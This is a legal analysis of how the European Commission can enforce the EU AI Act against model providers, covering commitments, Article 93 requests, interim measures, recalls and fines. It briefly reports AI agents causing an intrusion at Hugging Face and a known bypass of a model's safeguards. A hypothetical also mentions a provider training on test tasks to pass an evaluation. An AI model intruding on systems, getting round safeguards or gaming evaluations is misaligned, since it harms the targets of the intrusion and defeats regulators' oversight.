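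The online marketplace AliExpress made much broader commitments, which the Commission accepted in June 2025, 15 months after opening proceedings. They covered six areas, including recommendations, advertising and researchers' access to data (Chapman, 2025, *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*). AliExpress had to set up an internal monitoring team, and this time the company also had to accept an independent trustee who would report every year (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*).

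On the same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings that AliExpress had not done enough about illegal products, and in July 2026 it fined the company €550 million for this (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The fine was not a penalty for breaking the commitments. AliExpress reportedly plans to appeal and says that the Commission ignored its improvements and voluntary commitments (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million*, 2026). Its complaint has some basis, because the commitments also covered verification and detection systems meant to reduce certain risks. But the Commission had made clear from the start that it was settling only part of the case. It should also settle only part of the case when an AI provider offers a good solution to one risk and a poor one to another.

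The cases of TikTok and X show what a platform can gain by offering commitments. The Commission had objected to both companies' advertising archives. TikTok promised to show each advertisement in full, update its archive within 24 hours and disclose advertisers' targeting criteria, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*. Those promises became binding on 5 December 2025, the same day that the Commission fined X, partly over its archive. TikTok's commitments bind it for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026). Virkkunen said the Commission was "ready to accept solid commitments" from platforms that engage constructively, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission fines X 120M euros for DSA violations*.

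X later submitted an action plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). An action plan can resemble a set of commitments, but it comes after the Commission has found that the company broke the law. AliExpress had until 20 October to submit its own plan, according to the Dutch regulator ACM.

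### Writing a promise that can be checked

Suppose an invented provider called Halden sells a model that can help attackers break into company networks. The AI Office evaluates it with 200 hacking tasks and makes five attempts at each, using known tricks to get around the safeguards. The model succeeds in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally difficult, the chance that it completes a given task at least once is

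1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

It would therefore complete about 82 of the 200 tasks. Halden could truthfully report a 10% success rate, even though an attacker who kept trying would succeed about four times as often.

Halden now offers to "strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and arrange independent testing within 90 days". The Commission accepts and closes the case. By day 90, Halden has added a filter that lowers the success rate per attempt from 10% to 8%. It has also paid a consultant to test an older version of the model for two days. The current version still completes about 68 tasks when given five attempts at each.

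Halden has arguably kept its promise, because the safeguards are stronger and someone independent has tested something. The Commission could try to reopen the case on the ground that the measures are ineffective, but the two sides never agreed what would count as effective. The following terms would leave much less to argue about:

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | The commitments cover every version of the model that Halden offers in the EU, including updates. |
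| Metric | With safeguards on, the model completes no more than 10 of 200 new hacking tasks. The evaluator chooses the tasks and makes five attempts at each. One success counts as completion. |
| Deadline | Halden passes the test within 90 days of receiving the decision. If it does not, it disables the model's network tools for EU customers within two days and keeps them off until it passes. |
| Monitor | The Commission approves an independent evaluator, whom Halden pays. The evaluator sends the results to Halden and the Commission at the same time. |
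| Reporting | Halden reports on days 30, 60 and 90, then every three months for two years. Each report lists every version on the EU market and its latest test result. |
| Trigger for reopening | The Commission may reopen the case if a version fails the test, Halden releases an untested version or a report is more than seven days late. |

To meet this target, Halden would have to cut the success rate per attempt from 10% to about 1%, so a token filter would not be enough. The list of versions guards against the kind of error Microsoft made with its service pack. Because the evaluator chooses new tasks each time, Halden cannot pass by training its model on the old ones.

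If the model completes 34 tasks on day 90, Halden must switch off the network tools, with no need to debate whether the safeguards are "stronger". If Halden refuses, the Commission can reopen the case and request the same restriction as a formal measure, relying on the evaluation it carried out before accepting the offer. If Halden ignores that request, the Commission can fine it. The Commission can also use the failed test as evidence that Halden has breached Article 55.

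The Commission should also ask Halden to confirm in the commitments that the original test results are accurate. Like Microsoft in 2009, Halden will probably refuse to admit that it broke the law, but it may agree to the facts. The Commission would then have less to prove if Halden broke its commitments.

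## Requiring changes or taking a model off the market

If a provider offers no acceptable commitments, the Commission can request measures under Article 93(1) of the AI Act, the most drastic of which is to take the model off the EU market. A serious gap in the article is that its general power to request compliance does not cover the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. The Commission has not announced any request for measures so far. Stanciuc reports that a spokesperson said in early December 2026 that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic.

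### What Article 93 covers

In the text that the European Commission reproduces, the Commission may request the following "where necessary and appropriate":

- under point (a), steps to comply with the basic obligations in Articles 53 and 54, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy
- under point (b), measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if the AI Office has evaluated the model and the results raise "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk
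- under point (c), restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

Point (a) lets the Commission formally request that a provider write a missing copyright policy, but not that it test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, even though a failure to test is far more worrying. The Commission therefore has to find another way to enforce each duty in Article 55.

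| Duty in Article 55 | Closest available request | What the request cannot achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Complete technical documentation, under point (a) | Making the provider run a test it skipped |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Mitigation measures under point (b), after an evaluation | A better risk assessment, or any mitigation before the evaluation |
| Incident reporting | Information about the incident, under Article 91 | Making the provider report the next incident unprompted |
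| Cybersecurity | Mitigation measures under point (b), if the evaluation shows that weak security creates a serious systemic risk | Repairing weaknesses that fall short of this |

The documentation requirements are more useful for enforcement than they appear, because the Commission could use sparse documentation as evidence of a breach of Article 55. Article 53 and its annex require providers of models with systemic risk to describe their evaluation methods and results in detail, so a provider that has done little testing would have little to report.

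OpenAI's missing report on the RubyGems incident illustrates the gap. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission could demand the facts under Article 91. It could also fine OpenAI for failing to report if it could show that the incident was serious enough to require a report, though Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear on that threshold. But it could not use point (a) to request that OpenAI file the report.

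### Drafting slip or deliberate choice

The preamble suggests that leaving out Article 55 was a drafting mistake. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 164*, compliance with "the obligations" of model providers should be enforceable through requests for measures, and the recital makes no exception for Article 55. Article 88 also gives the Commission sole power to enforce Chapter V, which includes Article 55. It would be strange for legislators to let the Commission require corrections to copyright policies but not to the most dangerous models.

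Legal commentary has mostly read the article as if it referred to Article 55. Christoph writes that the Commission can require a provider to "comply with its obligations". An overview of the enforcement rules on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the Future of Life Institute, describes the power similarly. Neither discusses the missing reference, so they are weak support for a broad reading.

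There are also good arguments that the legislators left out Article 55 deliberately. Article 91 names Articles 53 and 55 together, so the drafters knew how to include Article 55. Point (b) already deals with systemic risk, and it requires an evaluation first. Because Article 55 is so general, the legislators may have wanted solid evidence before the Commission could tell a company how to make its model safe. When they reopened the Act in 2026 for the Digital Omnibus, they left Article 93 unchanged.

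This explanation works well for mitigation but badly for incident reporting, because nobody needs to evaluate a model to see that its provider has not filed a report. At least part of the gap is therefore more likely to be a slip.

It probably doesn't help the Commission, though. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. The Court also requires a clear legal basis for penalties, and a provider can be penalised for refusing a measure under Article 93. If the Commission used point (a) to request compliance with Article 55, the provider could refuse and would have a good chance of winning in court.

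One possible solution is point (c), which does not expressly require a prior evaluation. The Commission could request that a provider restrict its model in the EU until the provider has completed the missing tests. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should spell out which measures they could require, and suggested limiting internet access until a provider has solved its safety problems. The Commission could perhaps frame this as a restriction on availability by requesting that the provider offer the model in the EU only without internet access. But the more a restriction looks like a redesign of the model, the more easily the provider can object that the Commission is avoiding the evaluation that point (b) requires.

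The Commission could also argue that a provider that ignores Article 55 is breaching its duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3), since Article 93(1)(a) covers Article 53. This argument is strained, because if a general duty to cooperate could fill the gap, the limits in Article 93 would mean very little.

Fines are the most reliable answer. They cover Article 55 directly, as the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu also concludes. A fine punishes past conduct, but the Commission has to explain in its decision what the provider did wrong, and a provider that continues risks another fine. This route is slow, because the Commission must prove an intentional or negligent infringement before it can tell the provider anything binding about its testing. Adding "and 55" to point (a) would be a much simpler solution.

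### Why a "request" is binding

A request under Article 93 is in substance an order, mainly because Article 101 makes failure to comply with a requested measure a ground for a fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the legislators intended this. Article 93 itself does not expressly state that the provider must comply. The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu points out this difference from Articles 91 and 92, and suggests that the obligation comes from the general duty to cooperate.

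An Article 93 request is also an order that a provider can probably challenge straight away. Since *IBM* (1981), the EU courts have decided whether an act can be challenged by looking at its effect on a company's legal position, whatever its title. A request backed by a fine of up to 3% of turnover should meet that test, so the provider would not have to disobey first and contest the fine later. The Commission could avoid any doubt by issuing each request as a formal decision that describes the measure, gives reasons and sets a deadline. Article 93 does not require any of this.

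Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under Article 18 of the EU's general law on product checks. *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) requires the authority to state the exact grounds for a measure, communicate it without delay and tell the company how to challenge it. Before acting, the authority must give the company at least ten working days to comment. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

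Ten working days is normally two weeks, whereas a company has at least 21 days to respond before a fine. It may therefore have less time to argue against losing the EU market than against a small fine. The shorter period is defensible when a model is dangerous, because a fine is less urgent, but it leaves little time to commission new tests.

The ordinary procedure can be reasonably fast. After a formal alert from the scientific panel, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the same overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If it then gives the provider only the minimum time to comment, the Commission could request a restriction about a month after the alert.

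### Interim measures

A month may be too long if a company is about to release a dangerous model. In Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission gave itself the power to act faster by ordering interim measures by decision before it opens proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination.

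The Commission can use Article 5(3) without an evaluation, and it can do so for an infringement of any part of the Act, including Article 55. Suppose a company plans to publish a powerful model next Monday, and its own documents show that it never tested whether the model could help someone develop biological weapons. The Commission could order the company not to publish it.

The March 2026 draft already contained the clause. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported that the clause would let the Commission take a model off the market before any formal finding. The final text sets no maximum duration for an order. It also applies only before proceedings open, which is odd, because the danger does not end when the Commission starts a formal case.

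The bigger problem is that the Commission may not have had the authority to give itself this power. The AI Act does not mention interim measures against model providers. The regulation relies on two provisions of the Act, one on evaluations and the other, Article 101, which allows "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order issued before such proceedings, without an evaluation of the model, is hard to fit under either. The regulation's preamble does not explain the clause.

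A provider would find ample support for a challenge in the case law. In a 2014 judgment on EURES, the EU's network of job services, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act can add detail to a law but cannot supplement or amend it. In 2012 the Court annulled EU rules on sea patrols, partly because they gave border guards powers over people that only the legislature could grant. Stopping a product launch interferes less with fundamental rights than boarding a boat does, but it still restricts a company's freedom to do business. The Digital Services Act and EU competition law both expressly authorise interim measures, limit each order to a specified period and allow fines for breaking it.

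The Commission's best precedent for ordering interim measures is *Camera Care* (1980). The competition rules of the time did not mention them either, but the Court found that the Commission could order them because its final decision might otherwise come too late to matter. In *Ford* (1984), the Court added that an interim order must not go beyond what the Commission could order in its final decision. Since the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93, a temporary ban on its release would arguably stay within that limit.

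This argument is respectable, but it supports an implied power under Article 93, which Article 5(3) doesn't mention. A court could well refuse to apply Article 5(3) if the Commission relied on it alone. A provider could raise this objection when it received an order, even if it had not challenged the regulation in 2026.

Enforcement is also uncertain, because Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine. If the company published its model anyway, then to fine it the Commission would have to prove the underlying breach of Article 55 or argue that its order was also a measure under Article 93.

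The Commission could avoid most of these problems by requesting a restriction under Article 93(1)(c) and using the urgency exception in Article 18. It could then act just as quickly, without an evaluation or a prior hearing, and could fine the provider for refusing. But it would have to show that the restriction was necessary and appropriate, which is harder than making a prima facie finding. A cautious Commission would probably cite both provisions.

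### The public reference to recall

On 11 September 2026, the Commission first raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents at a press briefing, spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the remarks from AFP.

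That article's headline, that the EU is threatening providers with a recall, is a slight overstatement. Regnier was answering a question about what the law allows, and he named no model that the Commission wanted to recall. The Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, which it would need to know before recalling any of them.

### What removing a model would involve

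The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall, reproduced in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), cover only AI systems. Withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, while recall aims to retrieve it from existing ones or disable it. The practical difference is small for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can refuse new customers and disconnect existing ones in the same way.

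Anthropic had to take Fable 5 down in June 2026 under the US export order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The government pointed to a known way of bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models had similar abilities. It then trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and access returned in stages.

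Withdrawing a model from the EU market should be easier than enforcing a ban based on nationality, because providers usually know a customer's billing address and roughly where a connection comes from. Some people would get around the block by disguising their location. Many businesses use models through cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft. Article 93 binds only the provider, so the provider would have to instruct those companies to cut off access too.

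The June episode also shows why an order needs conditions for lifting it. Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully sets out when operation may resume. Article 93 does not set this out either. The Commission can fill the gap by including in its request a test that the model must pass before it returns to the market.

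Suddenly withdrawing a model could break the products that other businesses have built on it. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to prepare for one by writing their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting, and by testing a second provider or a model on their own servers in advance. The Commission must also consider these customers, because its measures have to be appropriate. Unless the danger is immediate, it could first stop new sales or switch off the riskiest functions, and give existing customers a few weeks to move.

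Withdrawal is much less effective once people have downloaded a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The provider can delete its own download page and ask other websites to do the same, but it cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so a recall would amount to little more than a warning. The Commission's only good opportunity to act on such models is before release, which is also when it would most want to order interim measures, though its power to do so is doubtful.

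Withdrawal also does little about a model that is not on the market, even if the Act covers it. During the July incident, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. For those four days, the Commission could not have known which company to send a request to.

Another limitation, according to Pandit, is that a provider can reply that it has already shut down the model in question and now uses a different one. To guard against this, the Commission could define the model in its request by its original training run, so that the request also covers later versions from the same run.

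The Commission could sometimes act against a product rather than the model it uses. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the Commission's AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the AI systems it supervises. Such authorities remove unsafe products from sale, so the AI Office could take a model provider's own chatbot off the market. Other firms' products built on the same model mostly fall under national authorities. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn that this division of responsibility could delay action against AI agents.

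### The Italian orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority has twice moved quickly to restrict an AI provider, a step the Commission has so far only talked about. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. A leak of users' data ten days earlier added to the urgency.

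The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets authorities temporarily limit or ban data processing. The order restricted data processing rather than ChatGPT itself, but OpenAI could not run the service in Italy without processing its users' data, and it blocked Italian users within about a day. On 11 April the authority published a list of changes OpenAI had to make before the authority would lift the order. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal.

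The authority acted even faster against DeepSeek but achieved less. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people in Italy could reportedly still use the website. DeepSeek's downloadable weights also remained available, since the order covered only what the companies did with personal data.

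OpenAI wanted to return to Italy and had a list of what it needed to do, so the order worked. DeepSeek denied that the authority had any power over it, and no list of conditions would have changed that. A withdrawal under Article 93 would also depend on the provider's willingness to cooperate.

The Commission can't simply use the Italian method for systemic risks. A data protection authority can act only against breaches of data protection law, and a model can be excellent at hacking without breaching that law. National authorities also have less freedom to act against OpenAI than they did in 2023, when the company had no base in the EU. OpenAI has since set up a base in Ireland, so the Irish authority normally takes the lead, and others can impose only temporary urgent measures.

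### Restricting access under the Digital Services Act

Cutting off a service is much slower under the Digital Services Act. If the Commission has exhausted its other powers and a very large platform's infringement continues to cause serious harm, the Commission can ask the authority in the platform's home country to go to court. The Commission must first give interested parties at least 14 working days to comment. The national authority must then ask the company's management for a plan to end the infringement. A judge can restrict access only if the infringement involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The restriction lasts four weeks, and the court can extend it.

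| | Who decides | Main conditions | Speed and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italian data protection authority | Suspected breach of the GDPR and urgency | Blocked within about a day, back after four weeks with changes |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Italian data protection authority | Suspected breach of the GDPR and urgency | Order two days after the first questions, app gone from Italian stores, website reportedly still working |
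| Digital Services Act | National court | Other powers exhausted, serious harm, a crime threatening life or safety | Several weeks at least, restriction for four weeks at a time |
| AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Ten working days to comment unless urgent, no announced use yet |

The strict conditions make sense for online platforms, because blocking a social network also stops its users from speaking there. That concern is weaker for an AI model, although people rely on models for information too. The AI Act therefore lets the Commission act alone and much earlier.

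The Digital Services Act has the advantage that a court can address its order to companies other than the platform, such as those that connect people to the internet, so the restriction can work even if the platform refuses to cooperate. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can address only the model's provider.

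## Setting a fine

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching any of the four duties in Article 55, including those it cannot enforce by requesting a measure. A fine is the only financial penalty it can impose on model providers, because the AI Act gives it no usable power to charge them for each day of delay. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against any provider, so the size of a first fine is unknown.

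### Intent, negligence and the four grounds

The current text of Article 101, as reproduced by the European Commission, gives four grounds for a fine. Three are failures to cooperate, so the Commission can use them without proving that the provider's safety work was poor.

| Ground | What the Commission has to prove | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Infringing the Act's relevant provisions | For example, that the provider's testing fell short of the state of the art | The law did not clearly require the missing test |
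| Not answering an information request, or answering it falsely or incompletely | A lawful request and a missing or faulty answer | The question was unclear |
| Ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 | A lawful request and the provider's failure to carry it out | The measure was unnecessary or excessive |
| Refusing access to a model for an evaluation | A lawful decision and the provider's failure to open the model | The access it gave was adequate |

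A provider can be fined on any of these grounds only if it acted intentionally or negligently. This is easier to establish than it sounds. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a GDPR case, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities can fine a company if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not know it was breaking the GDPR. Its management need not have known about the conduct. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court held that a company can be fined even if it relied on bad legal advice.

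A provider that never checked whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon would be unlikely to succeed in claiming ignorance, since the Code of Practice names that risk. A provider that tested its model, but less than the AI Office wanted, has a stronger claim to ignorance. The Office can weaken that claim by writing to the provider early and explaining what it considers inadequate. If the provider then changes nothing, it can still argue that the Office is wrong about the law, but it can't argue that it was unaware of a problem.

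### One ceiling for every ground

With *T* for the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the maximum fine is the larger of

0.03 × *T* and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million figure governs.

Article 101 does not contain the lower ceiling that some accounts give for withholding information or access. Christoph puts that ceiling at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The figure comes from Article 99(5), as a chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows, and applies to false information given to national authorities or to the bodies that certify high-risk products.

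Since the Digital Omnibus, the lower ceiling also applies when a company misleads the AI Office about an AI system. A large company could therefore face a fine three times as high for a false answer about its model as for one about its chatbot.

Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for small companies, unlike Article 99, which caps their fines at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. The Omnibus extended the Article 99 rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. Under Article 101, a start-up that develops a general-purpose model and has a turnover of €10 million faces a theoretical maximum fine of €15 million, one and a half times its turnover. The Commission could hardly impose that much, since every fine must be proportionate.

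If a provider belongs to a large group, its maximum fine depends on whether the whole group's turnover counts or only its own. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, reads the Act's penalties as based on group turnover. Christoph seems to assume the same when he estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent. Article 101 mentions only the provider's turnover. In *ILVA* (2025) the Court of Justice used group turnover to calculate the maximum fine under the GDPR, but the GDPR's preamble expressly adopts competition law's broad concept of a company, and Article 101 does not. Freshfields is probably still right, because otherwise a group could lower its maximum fine by putting its model into a subsidiary with little revenue.

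The "preceding financial year" is presumably the one before the decision, as in competition law. The choice of year matters because the industry is growing fast. If a provider's turnover rises from €5 billion to €20 billion while the Commission investigates, the maximum fine rises from €150 million to €600 million.

### Choosing an amount below the ceiling

The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation provides a formula for calculating the fine from these criteria.

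In competition law, the Commission calculates fines under guidelines from 2006. It starts with up to 30% of a company's yearly sales of the products concerned, multiplies this by the length of the infringement in years, then adjusts the result. If it used this method for a model with €1 billion in yearly EU sales, a rate of 10% and a breach lasting half a year would give €50 million before adjustments. But the method works poorly for some AI models. A company that gives its model's weights away has no sales to start from, even if the model is the most dangerous on the market.

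The duration of the infringement will probably keep the first fines down. The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, and a provider would object strongly if the amount reflected earlier months. In a decision adopted in spring 2027, the Commission could safely count less than a year of infringement.

The Commission must also take into account commitments that the provider has made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. These will usually earn signatories a discount, as most commentary assumes, but the wording leaves open whether a commitment counts for or against the provider. If a provider promised in the Code to involve independent evaluators and then quietly didn't, the promise would be good evidence that it knew what careful testing involved, which would make negligence easier to prove and a discount harder to justify. A company that never signed gets no credit, but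 the Commission cannot raise its fine for staying out of a voluntary code.

### From opening to decision

Formal proceedings begin when the Commission opens a case that could lead to a fine. Opening a case does not mean that the Commission has found a breach, and the implementing regulation sets no time limit for an investigation.

The next step is to send the provider preliminary findings. A recent case under the Digital Services Act suggests what these might contain when the duty is as general as the one in Article 55. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission named tactics that scammers had used repeatedly, such as AI-generated impersonations of public figures, and found that Meta had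 not assessed them sufficiently. It also noted that the risk had stayed largely the same through the company's first four annual risk reports.

The AI Office could build a case about a model in much the same way, by naming a known method of attack that the provider never tested. But it would have to move faster. The proceedings against Meta had been open since April 2024, and an AI company may replace its leading model several times in 32 months.

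Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the European Commission's file. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the provider itself receives the documents that the findings mention, with other firms' business secrets blacked out. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider must name in advance, see the full file, and they may not show it to the provider. If they go to work for the provider or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission.

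These restrictions will matter in any dispute about the state of the art. The most natural way to show that a company tested too little is to compare its testing with that of its competitors, whose answers to information requests may well be in the file. The company's engineers are best able to explain why a competitor's test would not have suited their model, but they cannot read about that test. The Commission also keeps its internal documents and the scientific panel's correspondence out of the file, unless it needs them to prove the infringement.

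The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or very roughly 39,000 words, not counting annexes of evidence. That is generous, but the minimum period may be tight. If the outside experts get the file after a week, and then take the full week allowed for requesting versions they can share with their client, only a week remains. The Commission can set a longer period, and in a technical case it should, because a rushed defence would give the provider a good argument in court.

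The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases. The Commission decides after the provider replies. It informs the AI Board of any fine "as appropriate", but the member states on the Board can't veto it.

The five-year limitation period starts only when a continuing infringement ends, and it stops running while a case about the Commission's decision is before the EU courts. Once a decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine, or longer if it takes steps to enforce payment.

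### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount. This means that besides checking the Commission's figure for errors, they can substitute their own judgment and cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The EU courts can increase a fine, but rarely do. In 2007 the EU's lower court slightly raised a fine on the chemicals company BASF in a cartel case. Reductions are more common and often small. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.343 billion for its agreements with makers of Android phones. The General Court reduced this by about 5%, to €4.125 billion, and the Court of Justice confirmed the lower amount on 2 July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision (Willkie, 2026).

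The first fine under Article 101 of the AI Act will carry more legal risk than the Google Android fine did, because the Android decision rested on decades of case law about dominant companies and no court has yet interpreted Article 55. A judgment on what Article 55 requires may be worth more to the industry than the fine costs the company that challenges it.

### The missing daily penalty

If the Commission fines a provider for refusing access to its model and the provider still refuses, the Commission has to begin a new case. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets it charge a platform in the same position up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day of refusal.

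Article 101 gives the Commission the power to impose only fines, and mentions periodic penalty payments only in its rule on calculating the amount. Articles 10 and 11 of the implementing regulation likewise explain when the time limits for imposing and collecting periodic penalty payments restart or pause, although those time limits apply only to fines. The drafters probably copied the phrases from another EU law.

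No other provision clearly fills the gap. Recital 169 in the Act's preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, says that providers' duties should be enforceable "inter alia [among other things], by means of fines". That wording leaves room for another penalty but cannot create one. Articles 91 to 94 contain no power to impose daily penalties either.

The most promising legal basis for daily penalties is Article 75c, which the Digital Omnibus added (official text on EUR-Lex). It allows daily penalties against "operators" under the AI Office's supervision, for instance to make them answer a binding information request, submit to an inspection or keep their commitments. These operators include companies such as OpenAI, which sells a chatbot built on its own model. The article also covers breaches of the Act's "relevant provisions". Read alone, that phrase could include a breach of Article 55, and the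 Commission could then impose daily penalties until the company obeyed its decision.

This reading would probably fail in court. The AI Office's competence under Article 75(1) concerns obligations "in relation to" certain AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models, which the Omnibus's preamble treats separately. The Commission also seems to take the narrower view, since the draft procedural rules for Article 75c that it published on 12 October cover only AI systems (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The broad reading would also have the strange result that a provider would face daily penalties for neglecting its model's risks if it had a chatbot, but not if it sold only the model.

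Article 75c can still help indirectly. If a company blocks an inspection concerning its chatbot, the Office can impose a daily penalty until the company lets the inspectors in.

To get access to the model itself, the Commission can't rely on a daily penalty, but it can adopt a second access decision and fine the provider again if it still refuses. In theory this could cost the provider more, since two maximum fines in a year would come to 6% of turnover, compared with 5% for a year of daily penalties at the highest rate. But a daily penalty keeps growing while officials do other work, whereas each fine requires new preliminary findings, another reply and another decision. The Commission has never worked nearly fast enough against a large technology company to complete those steps twice in a year.

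A decision under Article 101 also contains no order to comply, whereas Article 75c requires the AI Office, where relevant, to order the company to correct the infringement within a set period. The Commission can punish an infringement under Article 101, but it must request any change separately under Article 93, and the general power to request compliance in that article does not cover Article 55. Legislators would therefore need to amend Articles 93 and 101 to make a daily penalty fully useful.

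### How the ceilings compare

In this table, percentages for fines refer to worldwide annual turnover, and percentages for daily penalties refer to average daily turnover. Where the table gives both a percentage and a fixed amount, the higher one normally applies.

| Law | Highest fine | False or withheld information | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models | 3% or €15 million | Same as the highest fine | None |
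| AI Act, systems supervised by the AI Office | 7% or €35 million for banned practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | 1% or €7.5 million for false answers | Up to 5% |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | 1% | Up to 5% |
| Digital Markets Act | 10%, or 20% for some repeated breaches | 1% | Up to 5% |
| Competition law | 10% | 1% | Up to 5% |
| GDPR | 4% or €20 million | 4% or €20 million for denying an authority access to information | None in the GDPR itself, though some national laws add one |

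A company whose model poses a systemic risk faces the lowest percentage ceiling on fines in the table, lower than for mishandling personal data. The compliance website Annexa ranks the AI Act second only to the Digital Markets Act among the EU's digital laws, but that is true of banned practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation, and not of models. For companies with systemic-risk models, the AI Act is stricter than most of the other laws only when they mislead or obstruct the regulator.

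### The fines under the Digital Markets Act

The best recent evidence of how the Commission sets fines when the legal maximum is high comes from the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules of conduct for the largest digital companies. In April 2025 the Commission imposed the first fines under that law. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either pay for a subscription or accept personalised advertising.

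The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) took the fines as a sign that the Commission was willing to impose consequences. The Commission was willing, but the fines were small for these companies. Each was between 0.1% and 0.2% of a year's turnover, under a law that allows up to 10%, as The News International's *Apple loses legal challenge against EU Big Tech rules* (2026) notes.

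Both companies changed their conduct after the fines, but slowly and partly on terms they chose. Apple announced new App Store rules in June 2025, as its 60 days to comply ran out. These let developers promote outside offers more freely but also introduced new fees. In December 2025, after the Commission had warned it about daily penalties, Meta agreed to offer EU users an option with less personalised advertising from January 2026. Both companies also challenged their fines in court.

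The timing suggests that the deadlines, backed by daily penalties, did at least as much as the fines to bring about compliance. A company can avoid daily penalties by complying in time, but complying does not reduce a fine it has already received. The AI Act's rules on models have no equivalent to the Digital Markets Act's daily penalties.

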